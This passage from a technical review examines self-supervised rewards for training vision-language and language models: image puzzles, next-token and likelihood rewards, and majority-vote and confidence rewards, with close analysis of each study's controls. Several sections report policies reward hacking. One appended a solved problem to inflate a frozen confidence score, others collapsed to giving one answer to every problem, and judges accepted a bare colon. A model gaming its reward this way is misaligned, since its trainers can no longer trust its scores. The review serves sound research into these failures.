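Xie and colleagues replicated Wu and colleagues' experiment with the official code, training the same 7-billion-parameter model on jigsaws and testing it on the same 13 benchmarks. The average gain was 2.9 points, close to the 3.2 points in the original work.

Gains on individual benchmarks were less stable. The gain on MMStar's questions about fine detail fell from 6.1 points in the original to 1.1 in the replication, while the gain on MME-RealWorld rose from 2.6 to 4.2. Some of these tests are also small. A 6-point rise on MMVP, for example, means 18 more correct answers out of 300. The average gain is therefore more trustworthy than claims that a particular puzzle improves a particular skill.

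There is fairly good evidence that the gain depends on the training method as well as the puzzle. When Wu and colleagues trained the model to copy the right jigsaw answers instead of using a reward, its average score rose by 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Supervised training also lowered accuracy at locating described objects by 5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by almost 3. Wang and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller model.

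The evidence that self-supervised rewards can beat labelled ones is weaker. Wu and colleagues' model averaged 62.1%, while the best of three same-sized models trained with other rewards averaged 60.2%. But two of those three had trained largely on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and the tests mostly measured how well a model notices what is in a picture. Labelled rewards did better than self-supervised ones in Guo and colleagues' comparison, where the labels came from the benchmark itself.

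### Where the teams disagree

Guo et al. found that harder jigsaws made transfer worse, while Wu et al. and Xie et al. found that they made it better. Partial credit may explain the difference, since only Wu et al. and Xie et al. gave it. Wu et al. report that without it their model failed to learn nine-piece jigsaws at all. On rotation, Guo et al. and Xie et al. both rewarded only the exact angle, and both found that the harder version was worse.

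The results also differ on whether combining puzzles helps. Guo and colleagues' mixture did worse than their best single task. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points from the best single puzzle, 3.0 from just two puzzles, and 3.4 from all five. However, they trained on single puzzles for 1,000 steps and on mixtures for 2,000, so some of the advantage may come from longer training. Liu and colleagues' mixture of five was best on only three of seven measures, which suggests that a mixture is a reasonable default for general use but not for improving one particular skill.

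The effect of model size is even less clear. Moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters almost eliminated the gain in Wang and colleagues' direct-answer tests and greatly reduced Guo and colleagues' gain on MMBench. But it reduced Liu and colleagues' gain only slightly, and Xie and colleagues' gain grew from 3.4 to 3.8 points. The puzzles probably explain part of this variation, since Wang and colleagues used jigsaws of only two pieces, which both models learned to solve almost perfectly.

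Gains may depend more on the starting model's strength than on its size, with stronger models gaining less. Training on Liu and colleagues' puzzles improved the newer Qwen3-VL-4B by 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 and 3.9 points for the two older models. A Qwen3-VL model also gained about 1 point on most video questions in He and colleagues' study. But the trend is not firm, because MiMo-VL-7B gained 2.9 points in Xie and colleagues' study despite starting almost 5 points above the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size.

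### Adding puzzles to ordinary training

Developers can combine self-supervised rewards with labels. In *ViSS-R1*, Fang, Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on self-supervised puzzles for 500 steps and then on labelled questions for 1,000. The puzzles included working out whether a video was playing backwards and which two clips had been swapped. Adding the puzzle stage improved results on all six of their video benchmarks.

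They also combined the two kinds of training in one step. The policy receives an altered video, identifies the alteration and answers an ordinary question about the original. It earns 0.5 for identifying the alteration and up to 1 for the answer. This arrangement may be closer to how a developer would use puzzles, because it keeps a direct reward for answering people's questions, but the results can't show what puzzles achieve alone.

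### Would it work on much larger models?

The largest model that any of these teams trained had 8 billion parameters, so their gains are weak evidence about the far larger models behind leading chatbots. But the puzzles are not necessarily too easy for larger models. On 2,700 questions that He and colleagues made from their three video tasks, GPT-5 averaged 58.7% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 30.5%. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model rose from 19.5% to 51.9% after training.

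A program can also make the puzzles harder without new labels. GPT-5 correctly ordered the clips for 39% of videos cut into six, but only 27% of those cut into eight, so a large model would still have something to learn from such rewards. It is uncertain whether it would improve at anything else, because the 8-billion-parameter model gained 32 points on the puzzles but only about 1 point on most ordinary video questions.

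## Can ordinary text supply its own rewards?

Self-supervised rewards can come from text as well as pictures, but with ordinary next-token training a model can learn from the same text using much less compute, because it learns from every word without writing out any reasoning. A reward is worth the extra compute only if reasoning before predicting teaches the policy more than further ordinary training would. The natural control is a copy of the model that continues ordinary training on the same text, but few experiments have included such a control that worked.

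Researchers have rewarded policies for reproducing hidden text exactly, for reasoning that makes that text more probable, and for writing something with the same meaning.

### Predicting the exact words

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The policy reads the start of a text, reasons in words and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the text is "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance" and the policy has seen it through "charge", predicting "size" gets a reward of 1 and predicting "magnitude" gets 0.

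The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already taught to reason, on the text of 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a smaller model selected the positions where its predictions were least certain, and the Qwen model made eight attempts at each.

On the easiest of three test sets, the untrained policy predicted 3.3% of tokens correctly when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% when it predicted directly. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that rise came from learning an unfamiliar task, and the gain over direct prediction was 3.5 points. Much of the early sampling was probably wasted. Across seven prompts, the untrained policy got at least one of eight attempts right at only 8.5% to 19% of positions. At the rest, all eight rewards would be zero, and the policy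 would learn nothing from GRPO.

RPT also helped on other tasks. With reasoning, the model's score rose from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, two broad sets of exam questions. The paper reports leads of 7 and about 22 points over a 32-billion-parameter model, but those figures match the leads over the 14-billion-parameter model answering without reasoning. The leads over the larger model, which also answered without reasoning, are 1.8 and 14.6 points.

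Dong and colleagues also trained a control on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. On 200 questions with checkable answers, RPT raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3%, while the control training lowered it to 10.7%. The starting model had learned to reason at length before answering, and training on plain written solutions probably undid that habit. We therefore can't use the control to measure how much the model learned from the text itself.

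*LoopRPT* (2026), which applies reinforcement pre-training to models that run their input through the same layers several times, had a more convincing control. The reinforcement method raised scores on every measure, while continued next-token training on the same maths text for the same number of steps changed scores little except on the MATH500 benchmark.

### Restoring a mathematical solution

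Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, turned worked solutions into puzzles. Their method, MR-RLVR, has two stages. In the first, the policy either fills in hidden formulas and theorem names or puts shuffled steps back in order:

- fill-in reward = average match between the policy's entries and the originals
- ordering reward = 1 − (steps in the wrong position / total steps)

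For the fill-in reward, a program first compares the mathematics and falls back on similarity of wording, so an answer doesn't have to be an exact match. The ordering reward is the fraction of steps in the correct position. If the policy swaps two neighbouring steps out of six, it earns 0.67. If it moves the first step to the end and leaves the rest in sequence, every step is in the wrong position and it earns nothing. Some proofs work in more than one order, but only the recorded order earns full reward.

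The second stage is ordinary GRPO on 5,000 problems with known final answers. Wang and colleagues compared the full method with GRPO alone on four maths benchmarks, counting a single attempt at each problem. Adding the puzzles raised the average score from 26.8% to 28.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 0.8 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason.

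The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 9.86%, sounds larger because it weights small scores the same as large ones. Nearly half of it comes from one model's rise from 2.03% to 2.76% on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition. With 64 attempts per problem, the rise amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 1,920.

The team also argues that the puzzles make training more efficient when data are scarce. But with only 1,000 or 3,000 problems in the second stage, the smaller model's average single-attempt score rose by just 0.3 points. Its chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem at least once in eight attempts rose by 3 to 4 points.

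No control model learned from the same solutions by ordinary training. The GRPO-only models didn't train on those solutions, so the small gain could come from the text, the extra training or the puzzles.

### Rewarding a more probable text

An exact match gives no credit to reasoning that brings the policy closer to the right word without reaching it. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement in probability instead. The policy writes a thought, and a program then looks up the probability it gives to the real next token:

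reward = log p(next token | text so far and thought) − log p(next token | text so far)

If a thought raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.20 to 0.50, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.50/0.20, or about 0.92. If a thought lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.10, the reward is about −0.69. Different thoughts usually get different rewards even where the next token is hard to predict, because the policy doesn't have to sample the correct token.

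RLP's baseline is the probability that a slowly updated copy of the policy gives a token without a thought. The paper presents this baseline as a safeguard against reward hacking, but it is the same for every thought about a given token. It therefore cancels out when RLP subtracts the group's average reward, just as a judge's uniform leniency does in GRPO. As a result, training favours the policy's better thoughts over its worse ones but doesn't directly compare thinking with not thinking.

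Of these methods, RLP has the most informative controls. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a curated set of reasoning texts and on a general mix of academic papers, maths textbooks and web material.

| Training | Text | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| Next-token | Reasoning set, 170 million tokens | 37.1% | 35.8% |
| Next-token | Reasoning set, 6 billion tokens | 43.9% | 37.7% |
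| RLP | Reasoning set, 170 million tokens | 49.8% | 42.5% |
| Next-token | General mix, 1 billion tokens | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| RLP | General mix, 1 billion tokens | 46.4% | 39.7% |

When trained on the same 170 million tokens, the control gained only 8% as much as RLP in maths and 16% as much in science. But RLP used more computing, because it generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each to score one token per document. A control trained on 6 billion tokens used about as much computing as RLP, and it gained 58% as much in maths and 40% as much in science.

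On the general mix, next-token training produced 90% of RLP's gain in maths. RLP's advantage on this mix was almost entirely in science, where the control got worse. The benefit of rewarding thoughts therefore depends on the text and what the benchmark measures.

Later training also reduces RLP's advantage. After all versions had the same supervised training and reinforcement learning with checked answers, RLP's overall lead over the next-token control on the general mix fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. In a test on a 12-billion-parameter model, a lead of 18.5 points fell to 2.8. The paper says the gains compound, but this is true only in the sense that RLP stayed ahead. Before its later training, the larger comparison model scored 80% on MATH500 but 72% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. It may therefore have been losing marks for how it presented its answers, a problem that almost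 any further training could fix.

The same team compared RLP with RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When both methods rewarded the same number of tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%, barely above the untrained model's 35.2%. In another comparison, RPT rewarded many more tokens than RLP and came within 1.7 points of RLP's score.

### Predicting the next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) applies a likelihood reward to whole chapters. In its method, VR-CLI, the policy reads information about a story and writes a plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a frozen copy of the original model predict the chapter the story's author wrote.

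The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict:

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

A plan that reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.6 improves it by 2%, which is enough for the full reward of 1. An improvement between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, one between 0.05% and 1% earns 0.5, and anything less earns nothing. A 2% reduction is larger than it looks, because it raises the average log-probability by about 0.02 per token, or by about 40 in total over a chapter of 2,000 tokens.

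Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22 books and tested it on four others. People who worked in creative writing preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to those by the same model without planning (76.5%) and with untrained planning (64.7%). Each figure rests on at most 20 comparisons, so the second could be due to chance. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with human preference at 0.33, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to a model's.

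Supervised training on the same books was again a poor control. The supervised model overfitted to the small collection and repeated itself so badly that readers preferred the untrained model 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that more books would have helped. The comparison shows that VR-CLI worked better on a small dataset, but not how it would compare with a well-trained supervised model.

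### When the reasoning disappears

The same kind of reward works on questions with reference answers. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriFree, which has the policy write its reasoning, then inserts the reference answer and uses the probability the policy assigns to that answer as the reward. If the policy would give the reference answer 30% of the time after a particular piece of reasoning, an exact-match check would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample after that reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with a separate model checking its answers.

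Multiplying token probabilities makes this reward sensitive to wording. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but increases the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the average probability, subtracts the average when the model answers without reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks when trained with RLPR's reward, 52.6% with a rule-based checker and 49.4% with VeriFree.

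*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, February 2026) compares several such rewards on short maths answers and on long answers that a program can't easily check. The table shows its results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy is measured on MATH problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH | Perplexity of reference proofs | Length of reasoning before proofs |
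|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 tokens |
| Exact match | 55.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Probability of the answer | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 tokens |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 tokens |
| Log-probability of the answer | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 tokens |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 tokens |

On short answers, all the rewards worked about equally well by this measure. But when the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy was 55.4% after exact-match training and only 44.2% after log-probability training. A log-probability reward heavily penalises the model for giving the reference answer a probability near zero, so it encourages the model to spread probability across several answers.

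The model learned nothing from the plain probability reward on proofs. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Raising every token's probability to 0.51 leaves the proof's probability close to zero but increases its log-probability by about 4. The log-probability can therefore still be used to distinguish better reasoning from worse when the probability itself is too small to use.

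In this experiment, the log-probability reward did no better than supervised training on the same proofs, and it reached that level by cutting the model's reasoning to five tokens, about as many as the answer format required. At the start of training, reference answers tended to be less probable after longer reasoning, so the reward favoured shortening it. The reasoning later grew back on short maths answers but not on proofs. Penalties for short reasoning kept it long but made predictions worse.

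Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that another team, using a related reward, eventually beat supervised training on long answers after training about ten times as long. RLP also kept its long thoughts. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that RLP updates only the thoughts. The methods in this comparison also train the policy to produce the reference answer, which it can learn to do without thinking.

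### A judge returns

Neither exact matching nor likelihood gives full credit for saying the right thing in different words. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RLPT, a method in which the policy predicts whole sentences and a language model gives each prediction 1 if its meaning matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. The policy predicts the next sentence in one task and fills in a hidden sentence using the text on both sides in the other.

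At first the judge accepted a prediction only if it meant exactly the same as one sentence of the original. The policy often wrote the content of several sentences at once, so the judge rejected correct predictions for being too long. Li and colleagues then gave the judge a passage of several sentences from the original and had it accept any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage in meaning. This led to longer responses and better maths results.

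RLPT still needs a judge, though it doesn't need human labels. The text gives the judge a reference, which should make judging easier, but AI judges with reference answers have accepted responses containing only a colon. Accepting any prediction that matches the beginning of the reference could make this worse, since an empty prediction technically matches the beginning of every text. RLPT's benchmark scores rose, so the policy probably didn't learn to exploit this weakness on a large scale, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge was right.

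RLPT started from a policy that had already had supervised training on instructions, because a model fresh from pretraining could not follow the task. From that starting point, it raised the average over six general benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The largest single gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 16.7% to 28.3%. Guessing among that test's four options would score 25%, so the gain may mostly come from the model giving more answers in a usable format.

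On five maths benchmarks, RLPT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 5.8 points. After the models with and without RLPT both had reinforcement learning with checked answers, the advantage was 1.8 points. No control model continued next-token training on the same text, so the reward's contribution is unknown. The maths training data also included curated questions and answers, which could have raised scores without a reward for predicting sentences.

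*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) avoids using a judge by rewarding a predicted continuation when a model's internal representations of it are similar to those of the real text. Giving credit for similar meaning in this way was no better than requiring the same words, at least on 12 tasks with long documents. A small model that trained briefly on each prompt before answering averaged 17.5 with this reward and 18.0 with exact matching, compared with 16.9 without the extra training.

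### How much of this is raw text?

Some of these methods could in principle use any document, while others need material that people or models have prepared. The experiments often used more preparation than the methods require.

| Method | What the data must contain | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| RPT | Any text | Competition maths problems with solutions |
| RLP | Any text | Reasoning sets, academic papers, maths textbooks and web material |
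| RLPT | Any text, plus a model to judge matches | Web text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and curated maths questions |
| VR-CLI | A text and its real continuation | Books with chapter summaries, character sheets and a synopsis of the chapter to predict |
| MR-RLVR | Worked solutions, then problems with final answers | Proofs and model-written solutions, with another model choosing what to hide |
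| VeriFree and RLPR | Questions with reference answers | Sets of reasoning questions |

The synopsis in VR-CLI averaged 7% of the chapter's length and gave the policy a rough outline of what would happen. The policy therefore learned to expand that outline, which is easier than working out where a story should go next. In MR-RLVR, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote some of the solutions before a DeepSeek model marked the formulas to hide and divided the solutions into steps. A program could still score the answers, but the task already depended on other models' judgments.

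RLP provides the best evidence for largely unprepared text. With 170 million tokens from academic papers alone, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average across maths and science from 34.2% to 41.7%. The curated reasoning set raised the average to 43.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on text selected for reasoning. However, there was no control run using ordinary next-token training on the academic papers alone, and on the general mix that included them, ordinary training produced most of the gain in maths.

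## Can a model's agreement with itself serve as the reward?

A developer can train a policy on maths problems that come without answers by rewarding either the answer it gives most often or the answers it is most confident in. The policy's own outputs then determine the target, whereas the correct answer for a hidden sentence or a rotated photograph is known independently of the policy.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a well-known version of the majority-vote reward:

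reward = 1 if the answer is the most common one in the group, and 0 otherwise

The vote used 64 sampled solutions per problem, and GRPO used 32 of them. The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, so 17% can be enough to win.

Confidence rewards don't need a vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary of V tokens:

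self-certainty = −average of log(V × p)

The average covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer, and p is the probability the policy gave that token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give a score of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right.

### Sharpening

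Suppose training includes a KL penalty with weight β, and the policy trains on a fixed reward until it has nothing more to gain. The resulting policy is the old one, reweighted:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now take a problem on which 60% of samples give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. The vote rewards the wrong answer. With β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.39, so:

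- wrong answer: 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43
- right answer: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40
- new share of the right answer: 0.40 / 4.83, or about 8%

If the shares are reversed, the same arithmetic raises the right answer's share from 60% to 92%. Researchers call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on an answer the policy already favoured. The right answer only has to be the most common one for its share to grow. If it starts at 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each, its share rises to 76%.

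A penalty tied to the original model would stop the right answer's fall at 8%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what happens when each new policy instead becomes the starting point for the next. In the example, the right answer's share would then fall to 1.2% after a second round and 0.2% after a third. They prove that the policy ends up giving only the answer that led at the start, as long as that answer stays in the lead and every update increases its lead. Tying the penalty to the original model wouldn't help much at the penalty weights developers often use, because at β = 0.001 the formula multiplies the winning answer's odds by exp(1,000).

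The vote can also pick a wrong answer by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this from the case where the policy's most common answer is wrong. If a policy is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of three samples picks the wrong answer 35% of the time, and a vote of 65 samples about 5%. More samples don't help when the policy's most common answer is wrong.

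### What the vote can buy

A policy that is right 60% of the time can already do much better by answering each question 65 times and voting, but this takes 65 times as much compute. Sharpening gives most of that benefit with a single answer, and it needs no labels.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps with a vote among its own answers as the reward, and trained a copy on the same problems with true labels. On MATH-500, training on the vote raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6. Training on true labels raised single-answer accuracy by 26.2 points and vote accuracy by 9.9. Most of the gain from the vote therefore came from the model learning to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting over 64 samples.

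Zuo and colleagues' results look even better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and tested it on the same questions. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four benchmarks.

Some of this gain probably does not reflect better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 26% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36% on the middle one. The lower score on easier problems probably means that the model was failing to finish or present its answers, which averaged 2,339 tokens on the easiest level, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easiest problems, it scored 71% on them, and its answers averaged 624 tokens.

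Zuo and colleagues argue that the vote is more reliable than it looks. On AIME 2024, it initially chose the right answer for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This is because when the vote was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and properly received 0. I don't find the 92% very reassuring. The policy was right in about 13% of its attempts, so a grader that gave 0 to everything would have been correct about 87% of the time.

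Confidence rewards can also work, at least for a while. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards:

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True labels | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

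In maths, training on the model's own majority vote worked as well as training on true labels, and training on self-certainty worked almost as well. The gains on code are harder to interpret because models trained on self-certainty also wrote longer answers and often reasoned before writing code, which may have helped more than the confidence itself.

### The rise and the fall

He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic and external ones. Intrinsic rewards come from the policy's own votes or probabilities. External rewards come from other sources, such as the unlabelled text that methods like RPT and RLP use, or a check that is much easier than the task, like running a program or verifying a proof.

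They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five intrinsic rewards on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. The vote at first matched true labels on three competition benchmarks. Then the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards also failed eventually, though in different ways:

- Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer favoured very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product.
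- Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

Tuning the batch size, number of samples, temperature and KL penalty mostly changed when the collapse happened. With the most stable settings the team found, it happened at around 1,000 steps.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme version with a 7-billion-parameter model. On DAPO, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true labels eventually reached. Later the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree.

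Voting is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) instead tested four confidence rewards on code and found the same trade-off, with early gains and a later risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

How well this works depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40, while most of the rewards stayed accurate throughout for a small Qwen model that had already learned to reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama model that had failed to improve with rewards from its own outputs could do so after supervised training on explicit reasoning.

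He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a test of which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, this time tracked the later gains well, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

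### Why are small training sets safer?

Sharpening explains why a policy might become certain of a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it would give that answer to every other problem or why the size of the training set matters. In experiments by He et al., training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition was also stable, and improved results on both AMC and AIME.

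In one test, researchers chose 32 problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong. The vote soon settled on wrong answers to all of them, yet scores on AIME and AMC still rose, so the policy must have learned something useful other than the answers.

Wilson and colleagues attribute such gains to the fact that all problems share the model's parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the parameters in the same direction. Across five models, the average update from the vote pointed in the same direction as the one from true labels, to within measurement error. In one batch, the vote chose a wrong answer on 76 problems, and the update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

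They also compared two ways of corrupting true labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Flipping 20% by the same length-based rule on every problem reduced the match with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Confidence rewards also favour the same kind of answer on every problem, and they matched the correct direction less well than the vote did.

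That explains the rise. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the fall comes from a race between a drift shared across problems and the sharpening of answers to each one. Its model has many yes-or-no problems, half leaning towards yes and half towards no. Each problem has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all the answers together. If chance produces a few extra votes for yes, the shared parameter shifts towards yes, which produces more votes for yes. Meanwhile, the policy increasingly favours the answer each problem already leans towards. Once it gives one answer to a problem about 79% of the time, that problem starts to dampen the shared drift instead of amplifying it.

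With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects signal from all of them. A larger set therefore gives the drift more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Collapse begins at roughly this many problems:

critical number = log(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial accidental lean, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and G is larger when the policy starts out less certain. In simulations, raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 cut the critical number of problems from 5,750 to 60. One setting gave 536, close to the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin. This match doesn't confirm the result, because Ding chose λ instead of measuring it in a language model.

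Ding then trained a small network to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed. Adding the direction back caused collapse, more often when the direction was stronger. Predictions of collapse based on the network before training matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

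As a remedy, Ding tested a bonus for variety across the whole batch. The policy can still become certain about each problem, but it loses the bonus if it gives the same answer to all of them. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the network, it kept the answers balanced between yes and no, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another shared pattern, unrelated to the sums.

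The two explanations are compatible. Wilson and colleagues followed the errors over only nine steps, and the errors were already building up slightly faster than purely random errors would. Neither paper shows directly that this build-up causes a large language model to collapse.

### Damage that the average hides

Training on a small set of problems can avoid a general collapse and still make a model worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem while three models trained on the vote. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, while its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems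 it could already solve. A stronger Qwen model was barely affected, getting worse on 0.8%.

Wilson and colleagues saw nearly the opposite on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, 13 had a right one after 20 training steps, and few changed from right to wrong. The two studies used different models and also trained them differently. Lin and colleagues trained theirs repeatedly on the same problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate under that kind of repetition.

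On the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer had initially won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it almost never won. Lin and colleagues therefore track how often the winning answer changes, reduce the rewards while it is unstable, give some credit to popular runners-up, and often skip problems whose winning answer has stopped changing after competing with others. This cut the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28% for the Llama model, and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 42.3% to 45.5%.

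### Delaying the collapse

The simplest protection is to stop training before the policy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels for 1% of the DAPO dataset, or about 170 problems, were enough to identify when performance peaked. Training only on the third of problems where the policy's answers agreed most with each other also prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and needed no labels. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes blocking updates on the tokens of the final answer, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it.

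Freezing the grader has opposite effects on vote-based and confidence-based rewards. Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and training became more stable with similar results. Yue and Vance's own-vote grader, which never collapsed, also used votes from before training. But when Zhao and colleagues froze the model that measured confidence, the policy learned within about 100 steps to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Extra text can change a frozen confidence score because the score depends on everything the policy writes, but it can't change whether an answer matches a frozen vote, which is a fixed answer key, though possibly a wrong one.

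Other remedies bring in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so that a wrong answer isn't rewarded just because it is common. He and colleagues tested self-verification on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The policy wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 as the policy exploited its own checking, then recovered. The policy solved more puzzles than it did with a confidence reward. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because checking is easier than solving, but the model still judged its own answers, and a calculator could have checked these expressions exactly.

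## How can self-supervised rewards fail?

A policy's majority vote can be wrong. If a program instead rotates a photograph by 90 degrees and the policy has to identify the angle, the correct answer is known, which removes grading mistakes. However, the policy may find the angle without recognizing what the photograph shows, and some photographs have no single correct orientation. Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward.

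### Colour fringes and matching edges

Researchers ran into shortcuts ten years before they used these tasks as rewards. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) showed a network two patches of a photograph and had it choose which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. The network was supposed to learn, for example, that a cat's ear sits above its face. To stop it from following lines from one patch into the next, they left a gap half a patch wide between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

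The network found another clue. Lenses focus colours slightly differently, so in some cameras the green layer of the image is a little smaller than the red and blue layers. This leaves faint coloured fringes that show where on the lens a patch came from, and knowing this for two patches gives the answer. The team noticed the problem when the network matched patches from the same part of different photographs, regardless of what the patches showed.

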